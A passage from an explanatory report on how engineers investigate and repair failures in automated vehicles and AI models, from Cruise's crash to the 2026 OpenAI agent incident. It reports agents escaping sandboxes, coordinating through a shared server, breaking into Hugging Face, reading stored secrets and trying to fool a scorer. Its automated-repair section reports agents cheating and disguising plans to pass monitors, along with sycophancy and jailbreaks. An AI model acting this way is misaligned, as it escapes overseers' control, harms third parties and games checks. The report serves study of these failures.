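The software then misclassified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so the car drove on for about 20 feet, at up to about 7 miles per hour, with the woman trapped underneath. She survived with serious injuries. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that a camera on the car's side had kept her legs in view, but the software had not tracked them as part of a person.

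Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions because it clears the lane, but in this case the safe stopping manoeuvre caused further harm. A pedestrian had been directly in front of the car and the software could no longer locate her, which should have been enough reason to stay still.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay stopped after a crash of this kind. It estimated that, without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Ordinary test driving was therefore unlikely to reveal the fault.

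The technical repair took about five weeks, but Cruise's account of the crash did much more lasting damage. Cruise staff met city, state and federal officials the morning after the crash. By then, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, according to a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired by Cruise. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but connection problems interrupted it in some of the meetings, and nobody told the officials what the car had done after it first stopped. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator.

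On 24 October California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, giving safety and misleading information as reasons. Quinn Emanuel did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership and a hostile attitude towards officials. But in a 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence NHTSA's investigation. It paid a fine of $500,000, on top of $1.5 million it had agreed to pay NHTSA. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing cost and competition. Cruise's lack of candour had kept its driverless taxis off California's roads while its competitors expanded, but it was not the only reason for the company's end.

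A regulator can examine a crashed car itself, but it depends on the company for the record of what the software detected and why the car moved. If the regulator cannot trust that record, it has no good way to judge whether the repair addresses the right fault.

### Waymo's recalls and whether they worked

Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, usually recalls its fleet by updating the software and filing with NHTSA, so no car has to go to a workshop. Waymo can check which version every car is running, which solves one problem from the DC-10 case, where factory records listed a part that workers had not fitted. It still has to find out whether the new version works. Because all the cars run much the same software, a fault or a bad repair affects the whole fleet at once.

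The school bus recall of December 2025 is the best test so far. US drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights, but Waymo's cars had passed such buses in Atlanta and Austin. Waymo reported that it had finished installing corrected software by 17 November 2025. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. These incidents show that the problem continued, but they do not prove that the update did nothing, since nearly a year had passed and Waymo was running more cars. Waymo had reported no collisions when it filed the recall, and the regulator could detect the continuing violations only because people outside the company, including the Austin school district, were recording them.

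On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, detected a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mile-per-hour limit, slowed down, but drove in. The same day, Waymo changed its maps and tightened its limits on driving in bad weather across the fleet, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). These changes narrowed the operational design domain. Waymo then recalled 3,791 cars and was still working on the software repair when NHTSA acknowledged the recall in May.

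Waymo used the same approach with freeway construction zones, and the problem came back. In May 2026 it restricted freeway driving, and in June it recalled 3,871 cars after its cars had entered closed stretches of freeway around Phoenix and San Francisco in at least 13 incidents, as Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports. After returning to the freeways, the cars had eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), which summarises Waymo's filing.

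California then barred Waymo from its freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide. On 19 November it filed a second recall over closed lanes, which covered 4,488 cars according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, and was still developing the repair. Keeping the cars off freeways removes the hazard only until Waymo lets them return.

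Waymo filed another recall the same day, covering how its cars behave at junctions where police direct traffic. It followed a collision in May 2026, in which a Waymo car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing traffic then hid the officer from view, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. As in Tempe, the car failed to act on something its sensors had detected moments earlier, though the filing does not establish that the cause was the same. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It is too early to tell whether the update worked.

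### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Despite its recalls, Waymo reports fewer injury crashes than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities. Its published figures cover 127 million miles without a human driver up to September 2025, and show about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries and about 80 per cent fewer with any injury.

The main objection is that Waymo makes the comparison itself and has to estimate the human crash rate. Many minor crashes go unreported, so analysts must guess the number. The human average also includes drunk drivers, old cars and trips in conditions that Waymo avoids. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo addressed some of these problems by using insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars led to about 90 per cent fewer injury claims than people driving recent-model cars. Waymo staff worked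 on that study too, but insurers have their own reasons to count claims accurately. The gap is large enough that errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain all of it.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. Human drivers in the United States have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the 3/n rule a fleet would need about 250 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower. An average can also hide particular weaknesses, since a fleet that injures far fewer people than human drivers do may still repeatedly pass stopped school buses.

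### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

Ford's BlueCruise steers a car and controls its speed on certain highways, and lets drivers take their hands off the wheel. Unlike a Waymo car, it requires the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The NTSB has investigated crashes involving this kind of partial automation since a fatal crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016.

In early 2024 two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise hit stationary vehicles at night and killed three people. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found that neither the drivers nor the cars had braked.

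In San Antonio on 24 February, a Ford Mach-E travelling at about 74 miles per hour hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane. A camera in the Ford monitored where the driver was looking. In the last five seconds before the crash, he looked at the road for only one second in total, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and spent the rest looking at the car's central screen. Each glance restarted the countdown to a warning, so the system classed him as attentive.

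In Philadelphia on 3 March, a driver who had been drinking was driving at 72 miles per hour through a 45 mile-per-hour construction zone. BlueCruise let drivers set a speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit. She was probably using her phone, and the monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The car's combined radar and camera system detected the stopped car ahead 0.4 seconds before impact, but with too little confidence to trigger the brakes.

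Ford, like Uber, had to balance missed hazards against false alarms. Radar often picks up bridges and other fixed objects, so manufacturers may hold back the brakes when only radar detects something stationary. The crashes also happened at higher speeds than the usual tests of automatic braking, which went no higher than about 50 miles per hour for a stopped car. From September 2029, a federal rule will require most new cars to avoid hitting a stopped vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour, including at night. The NTSB calculated that braking hard from the distance needed to meet that rule would have cut a 74 mile-per-hour impact to about 39. According to a study the NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury is about 76 per cent at the higher speed and below 1 per cent at the lower.

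The NTSB named the drivers' failure to respond as the probable cause of both crashes and linked that failure to overreliance on the automation. It asked Ford to make the driver monitoring system add up short distractions, keep automatic braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. It also asked NHTSA to set driver monitoring standards for all cars with this kind of automation.

Ford responded in a statement to CNN, carried by KVIA, that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That may be true, but it does not answer the NTSB's objection that Ford's design made it easy for drivers to stop paying attention. ISO 21448 tells designers to plan for foreseeable misuse. The NTSB also cites an insurance industry study that found no lower crash rate in cars with partial automation than in similar cars with only warnings and automatic braking.

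### Crash reporting rules

Since 2021 a standing order from NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. For partial automation such as BlueCruise, a company must report a crash if the system was on within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Companies originally had to report the most serious of these crashes within one day of learning about them. In June 2025 NHTSA changed the deadline to five days for all of them. The order has separate requirements for driverless cars, and it required Cruise to report its San Francisco crash.

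A company can report only the crashes it knows about. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. The data that Ford's cars sent to the company did not include whether an airbag had gone off.

Between July 2021 and December 2025 Tesla reported 2,439 crashes involving partial automation, about 85 per cent of the total, while Ford reported 35. Tesla's cars may have had more crashes, but most of its reports came from data the cars sent automatically. Ranking manufacturers by these numbers would penalise the one that detects its crashes best. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes, and asked NHTSA to require new cars with partial automation to notify their manufacturer of any crash that meets the reporting criteria.

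Federal rules also don't require cars to record whether partial automation was on. Without Ford's help, investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash. The NTSB asked for such records in 2017, after the Williston crash. NHTSA planned to consider a rule but dropped the plan in 2025. In March 2026 the NTSB closed its 2017 recommendations, judging the response unacceptable, and issued a new, largely similar one. The European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety and accident-avoidance systems since July 2022.

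## Repairing AI models after they fail, 2014 to 2026

Much of the software in a driverless car, and nearly everything that makes a chatbot work, is a learned model. Engineers set up a network of simple calculations instead of writing rules, and a training program adjusts the network's numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. A large language model, which produces text a word or part of a word at a time, has billions of weights.

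An AI model is harder to repair than a bracket or a line of code. The programmers who fixed Heartbleed could point to the missing check, but a model's wrong answer comes from many weights acting together, and the same weights also contribute to right answers. Dietterich (2025) points out in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?* that engineers have no explicit specification of correct behaviour apart from the training data.

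Engineers usually repair a model by training it further on examples of the behaviour they want, but this can make it worse at tasks that nobody thinks to retest. A chatbot picks its words partly at random, so a question that gets a bad answer once may get a good one on the next try, and a few successful tests are weak evidence that the repair worked. Every copy of a model has the same weights and therefore the same weaknesses, which is an extreme case of common-cause failure.

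### Adversarial examples

An image classifier is a model that names what is in a picture. In 2013 and 2014 Christian Szegedy, Ian Goodfellow and other researchers found that they could make a classifier give a wrong answer by changing the picture too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call these altered pictures adversarial examples.

Simple arithmetic explains part of the effect. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values each, contains 3,072 numbers. Suppose a program multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, and the weights are about the same size but some are positive and some negative. Random noise in the picture mostly cancels out. But if someone matches the direction of each tiny change to the sign of its weight, every change pushes the total the same way, and the total moves about √3,072, or 55, times as far as it does with typical noise. Real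 networks are more complicated, but this shows why a tester who adds random noise, as Miller's students did with Unix tools, can miss the weakness.

Researchers responded by adding altered pictures to the training data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this practice, called adversarial training, a precise goal. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average error small. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the error small even after an opponent has changed each picture in the most damaging way allowed:

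min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, L is the error and δ is the change to the picture. S is the set of allowed changes, such as those that move each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. In each round the computer first searches for the δ that raises the error most, then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered picture. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the search took seven steps, so each round needed roughly eight times the usual computation.

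After normal training, Mądry and colleagues' network named 95.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. After adversarial training it named 87.3 per cent correctly, making more than two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered pictures, but it still named 45.8 per cent correctly under the strongest attack in the study. When the team trained the network using a quick one-step search for alterations that would fool it, the network could handle pictures altered by that search but had no resistance to a more thorough one, so the training had in effect fixed one form of the fault but not the fault in general.

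Separately trained networks also shared weaknesses. In one test, two networks were trained the same way from different random starts. Images made to fool the first network cut the second's accuracy from 87.3 to 64.2 per cent. Images made in the same way to fool the second network directly cut it to 50.0 per cent, so well over half the damage carried over. Voting among similar models therefore has the same limits that Knight and Leveson found for separately written programs.

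### Why early defences fell

Many other defences looked better in their inventors' tests than they were. An attacker with full access to a model usually finds harmful changes by measuring how the error responds to small changes in the picture. Some defences made this measurement misleading, so the search failed even though the harmful pictures still existed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye et al., 2018) examined nine defences from a leading conference that year and found that seven relied on this effect.

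*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) describes it as a warning sign when attackers who cannot see inside the model succeed where attackers with full access fail. Extra access cannot make an attacker weaker, so this result means the full-access test was poor. Such a test gives false reassurance, as AECL's day of testing at Tyler had done.

### Robustness in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial training held up in these re-examinations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) still describes it as the most effective way to obtain robust classifiers, but identifies a fundamental difficulty, which is that it reduces performance on ordinary inputs.

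*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much accuracy on unaltered pictures was lost in 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 labels 93.6 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, and 75.28 per cent under a standard set of four attacks. The best ordinary model labels 99.5 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly, so the robust model makes almost 13 times as many mistakes on them. Some of that gap comes from differences between the networks. When Bunzel compared models of the same or similar design, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. The ImageNet figure is more reliable, because more than half the CIFAR-10 models were compared with a related network rather than one of the same design.

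In 2017 Mądry and colleagues hoped that robust models "may be within current reach". By 2024, the date of the newest models on the leaderboard, accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen by about 30 points. But the best model still misclassifies one attacked picture in four, and these scores apply only to changes within the agreed limit.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that the problem has become harder even to state for language models. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce material its developer meant it to refuse. It can be any text of any length, so there is no equivalent of the limit of 8 on each colour value, and people disagree about which answers are harmful. Automatic searches work poorly on text, and skilled people still found the strongest attacks. Developers therefore cannot run the inner search that adversarial training depends on, and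 mostly train against attacks they already know.

Measuring the result is also difficult. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful. If a defence filters answers with a model similar to the judge, both may miss the same harmful answers, and the defence will then get a near-perfect score. A model that refuses every request would also get a perfect score.

Rando and colleagues claim in their full title that this research is making no progress, but their argument supports only the weaker conclusion that nobody can reliably tell how much progress it is making. Still, a developer who says that a new model resists jailbreaks better than the last one should be able to show how hard somebody tried to break it.

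### Unfamiliar inputs and safe fallbacks

Models can also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with. Statistical theory guarantees good performance only on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training examples, and Dietterich warns that errors on other inputs can be arbitrarily serious. A model will still produce an answer for almost any input. Engineers can therefore add a detector for unfamiliar inputs. When it raises an alarm, the system withholds the model's answer and falls back on a person, a simpler program or a safe stop.

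A distance-based detector compares a new input with the training examples and raises an alarm if even the closest one is far away. A density-based detector estimates how probable such an input was in the training data. Moving a picture slightly sideways changes most of its pixels, so comparing raw pixels works badly. Detectors usually compare features that a network computes from the picture instead.

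The features a network learns can fail to distinguish new kinds of input from familiar ones. Dietterich reports an experiment in which a network learned six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and then received pictures from the other four. Most of the unfamiliar pictures landed away from the clusters formed by the known classes, but some landed inside them, where the detector could not identify them as new. The network had learned only the features it needed to tell its six classes apart. Similarly, a network trained only to tell cars from birds may not learn what distinguishes a car from a lorry. Training on much more varied pictures gives better features, but Dietterich concludes that no method can guarantee to detect everything new.

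False alarms limit detectors too. Suppose one input in 1,000 is unfamiliar, and a detector catches 95 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. In 100,000 inputs, it will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and miss five unfamiliar inputs. A car that stopped at every alarm would be a hazard in traffic. Making the detector less sensitive reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs through. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it delayed its cars' emergency braking. The fallback also has to suit the situation. Pulling over was the wrong one for Cruise's car, which had a pedestrian underneath.

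Dietterich wants developers to treat anomalies and near misses as early warnings, including those that don't violate the system's own rules. If a car must stay two metres from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps clear in time, the car will record that it kept its distance. Detecting the near miss requires calculating what would have happened if the pedestrian had stood still, which he describes as an unstudied problem.

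Developers can also search for hazards in simulation. In one system that Dietterich describes, a program altered the movements of nearby vehicles to create difficult situations for a self-driving system, and collisions rose by 376 per cent. After one round of retraining on the original data plus the new cases, the system still collided in 17.7 per cent of the simulated cases. These scenarios were deliberately hostile, so the figure does not directly measure performance in ordinary driving.

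Dietterich argues from such results that "design is never finished". A system that engineers have optimised against known hazards stays vulnerable to new ones, so they should keep the tools, data and people that produced the design ready to resume work. This is a sound response to hazards that nobody can list in advance, but it means retraining the model often, with new tests each time.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

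On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Researchers call this sycophancy. Many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, and an earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of users at 500 million a week.

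OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and whether it is safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

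This can happen without anyone deciding to reward flattery. In a hypothetical example, an honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering answer gets 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal makes up 80 per cent of the total and user approval the rest, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the main signal's share falls to 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

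Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, its other evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI gave more weight to those results than to its testers' concerns, which it later called "the wrong call". The user trial was a weaker check than it appeared because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which training had just begun to reward.

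By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Aircraft engineers have no equivalent repair, because they cannot return a cracked cabin to its condition a thousand flights earlier. Restoring old weights works only if the company has kept them and the older version is safe.

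OpenAI then promised to block a launch over problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and user trials had gone well. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release checks, planned trials with volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce even minor updates along with their known limitations.

The software developer Simon Willison (2025), who had found OpenAI's first statement thin, compared the longer one to a good postmortem of a service outage. In it, OpenAI was candid about its decision to overrule the testers. But it called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish the test results or the relative weights of the signals, so outsiders cannot check whether it identified the right cause.

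### Anthropic's three overlapping faults

In early August 2025 users of Claude, the AI model made by Anthropic, began reporting worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes them to the software and servers that run the model:

| Fault | Introduced | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to servers set up for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers on some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 | Corrected the routing from 4 September |
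| Wrong setting on one type of chip | 25 August | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and errors in code | Restored the old setting on 2 September |
| Faulty shortcut for finding the likeliest next words | 25–26 August | The best next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | Removed the change from 4 September, then replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation |

The routing fault at first affected 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread work between servers, which sent more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16 per cent of requests. Once a wrong server had handled a user's request, later requests from that user were likely to go there too, so some users had constant trouble while others had none.

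The word-choice fault began with an earlier repair. In December 2024 engineers noticed that the likeliest next word sometimes disappeared, and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to parts of the calculation running at different numerical precisions. In August they corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they thought they no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault that sometimes made the shortcut give completely wrong results. The Therac-20's interlocks had hidden a software fault in the same way. The failures came and went with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were on, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

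Anthropic missed the signal in users' complaints, which were hard to distinguish from normal grumbling at first, and did not open an investigation until late August. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the relevant conversations, and the company's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

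Random variation in test scores can hide a fault of this size. Suppose a model normally passes 80 per cent of a 1,000-question test. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8 per cent of requests go to the wrong server and all of those fail, the score drops by only 0.64 points. If 16 per cent do, it drops by almost 13 points, which is easy to notice, but only if the test runs through the same servers that customers are using.

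Anthropic decided to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. It also developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, added a check for unexpected characters before each release, and promised better tools for investigating complaints without exposing private conversations. Its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident resolved on 17 September, but the postmortem dates the end of the routing repair on Amazon's platform, where the fault had affected far fewer requests, to 18 September.

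### Automated repair

Dietterich suggests that AI could help engineers diagnose and repair faults. In March 2026, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton) reported that an automated agent had reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak in language models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) followed in August with a larger test, which gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of failure to repair in small open models.

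Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any result. After an automated monitor approved the code, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the outcome. The agents could see each other's results but not the test questions.

The score is the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that a repair closes:

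(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

Raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1.0. Chen and colleagues measured each failure on three to five benchmarks and combined the results with a geometric mean, so a repair that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero overall.

| Failure | Behaviour | Gap closed by the best repair |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploiting the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
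| Deception | Stating falsehoods under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Following instructions hidden in data | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complying with disguised harmful requests | 67% |
| Social bias | Letting someone's demographic group shape an answer | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Revealing personal information | 57% |
| Power seeking | Taking harmful or covert steps to gain advantage | 41% |
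| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Giving way to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours developing ideas. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best repair beat the best human idea on each of the seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents from a human idea did not improve their results.

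Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would score well by luck. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap on deception and humans 20 per cent. The human figure appears to be an average over all their ideas, which makes the difference look larger than it would if the best human idea were compared with the best agent attempt. The study is stronger evidence that agents can try many repairs cheaply than that they have better ideas than humans.

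The repairs generalised beyond the benchmarks the agents were optimising for. For all ten failures, the top method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they reduced nearly all the failures in Petri, an automated audit that tests a model in conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Repairs that agents developed against only one benchmark, however, did not generalise.

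Chen and colleagues used a narrower check for regressions, which ruled out a repair only if it clearly reduced performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A repair could therefore pass despite small losses in these skills or any loss in others. They did not test whether the repairs would last through long further training. Because repairing one failure can worsen another, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once in a separate trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released, but it was optimising for the same kind of audit used to score the result.

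The monitors caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. A few agents disguised banned plans to get them past the reviewer. Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code, so the two may share blind spots, and 39 is best read as a minimum.

Automated repair also depends on someone first measuring the failure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, so an agent of this kind would have had no score to improve. Chen and colleagues expect the same difficulty with failures that are rare or appear only in more capable models, and refer to an investigation of Anthropic's agents acting outside their tasks in 2026.

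## The AI agent incidents of 2026 and their investigation

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, so that it can work through a multi-step task without a person approving each step. A control incident is an event in which an agent takes significant actions that it was not instructed to take and that breach its operator's limits. Developers contain agents during tests by running them in sandboxes, which are computing environments closed off from the internet and other systems.

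In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents got past that isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and researchers from two outside organisations published their own the same day. OpenAI's staff had seen early signs of the behaviour in May and fixed one version of the fault days before the attack.

### A test with impossible tasks

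The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a flag, a string of characters that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking in its products to measure what the models could do without them. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

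Many of the tasks probably had no solution. They included 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's tests, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other. An agent that keeps working when it cannot succeed in the intended way will try other ways. OpenAI had also let some agents work on a task for far longer than its customers' agents can.

The agents had no direct internet connection, so they installed software from a shared server. Every sandbox's isolation therefore depended partly on that one machine. The relief valves at Browns Ferry had the same weakness because they shared an air tank.

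### The warnings from May to July

The table sets the events in OpenAI's account against the steps of the hardening loop.

| Date | Event | Step that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training leave each other notes on the software server, then use it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices. | Investigate |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run. They advise that it need not stop. | Investigate and change |
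| 5–6 July | After the server crashes, staff find that agents had taken it over, and rebuild it. | Investigate |
| 7 July | Hacking tests restart. | Verify |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet by a new route. | Detect |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Detect |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests. | Detect, more than a week late |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in the attack. | None |

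The incidents began with training tasks that OpenAI had unintentionally made impossible. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files that it could not reach. It tried to reach them through the software server and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking for a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became a message board. By 26 May agents had used it to reach the internet. Around then an OpenAI team saw the message board and the forbidden internet access, but the first repairs that OpenAI describes came in July.

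The alert of 27 June was the clearest chance to prevent the attack. Agents had gained administrator rights over the server the day before. Responders traced the alert to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff still advised that the run could continue. They may have considered the matter settled once the source was found, because a hacking test can be expected to set off security alarms. The agents kept control of the server for another week, until their traffic overloaded it late on 4 July.

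The responders did well on 5 July to take the server offline, preserve its storage, cancel the agents' credentials and block the routes the agents had used. The next day OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker. But although responders had identified the message board on 27 June, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or see why it mattered. Information had failed to reach the people who needed it at Babcock & Wilcox in much the same way before Three Mile Island.

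The repair therefore fixed only that one fault. On 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server failed, which was evidence that the old route was closed. About 35 hours later an agent reached the internet by a different route. The research model had been in training while the message board and internet access were available, and rebuilding a server could not remove what the model had learned. BOAC took a similar risk when it resumed Comet flights without knowing what had caused the first crash.

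By 13 July, agents had run their own commands on Hugging Face's live service, obtained keys to several of its internal systems and copied four private collections of its code. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer concerned about its own data.

The agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert at 12.03 on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17.37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. OpenAI did not connect the agents to Hugging Face until 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

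The attack faded on 12 July without anyone stopping it, largely because many of the agents' runs ended. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many ended at once.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that accepted them often delegated parts of the work. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the others. Agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

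The two reports give different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But after reading the research paper on ExploitGym, the agents acted as if an automated scorer would read their transcripts, the records of their reasoning and actions, and reject any flag they had obtained improperly. They searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to trick the scorer. OpenAI had apparently not built that check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags.

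The right repair depends on what the agents were trying to do. If they were trying to get the answers, moving the answers out of reach would remove much of the incentive. It would do little to stop agents that already have an answer and are trying to hide how they got it. The outside report is more convincing on this point because the researchers traced the agents' messages back to the reasoning behind them.

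OpenAI also examined the research model's training. In one exercise, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing it found a way to copy the hidden original and received a reward, which reinforced the cheating. In a training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed off-limits parts of their environment more often as training went on. OpenAI had taught its models to cooperate through an approved tool, and it thinks this habit carried over to places where cooperation was not allowed.

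### Two inquiries on one company's terms

The outside researchers were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and accepted free use of its models but no payment. They were independent in the sense that air crash investigators are, but had much weaker powers.

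OpenAI agreed to seven questions and set the period under study, 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the data came from after 7 July. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how the company had responded, or whether its planned repairs would be enough. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information. It limited the public report to thirty verbatim extracts of agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. According to a statement at the top of the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

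Manufacturers take part in NTSB investigations as parties, but in this case outside investigators joined the company's own investigation. Wijk and colleagues write in a footnote that they knew a difficult experience might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their decisions while drafting and editing. They stand by their conclusions, and the disclosure is to their credit, but air crash investigators don't have to worry about being invited back because they don't need an invitation.

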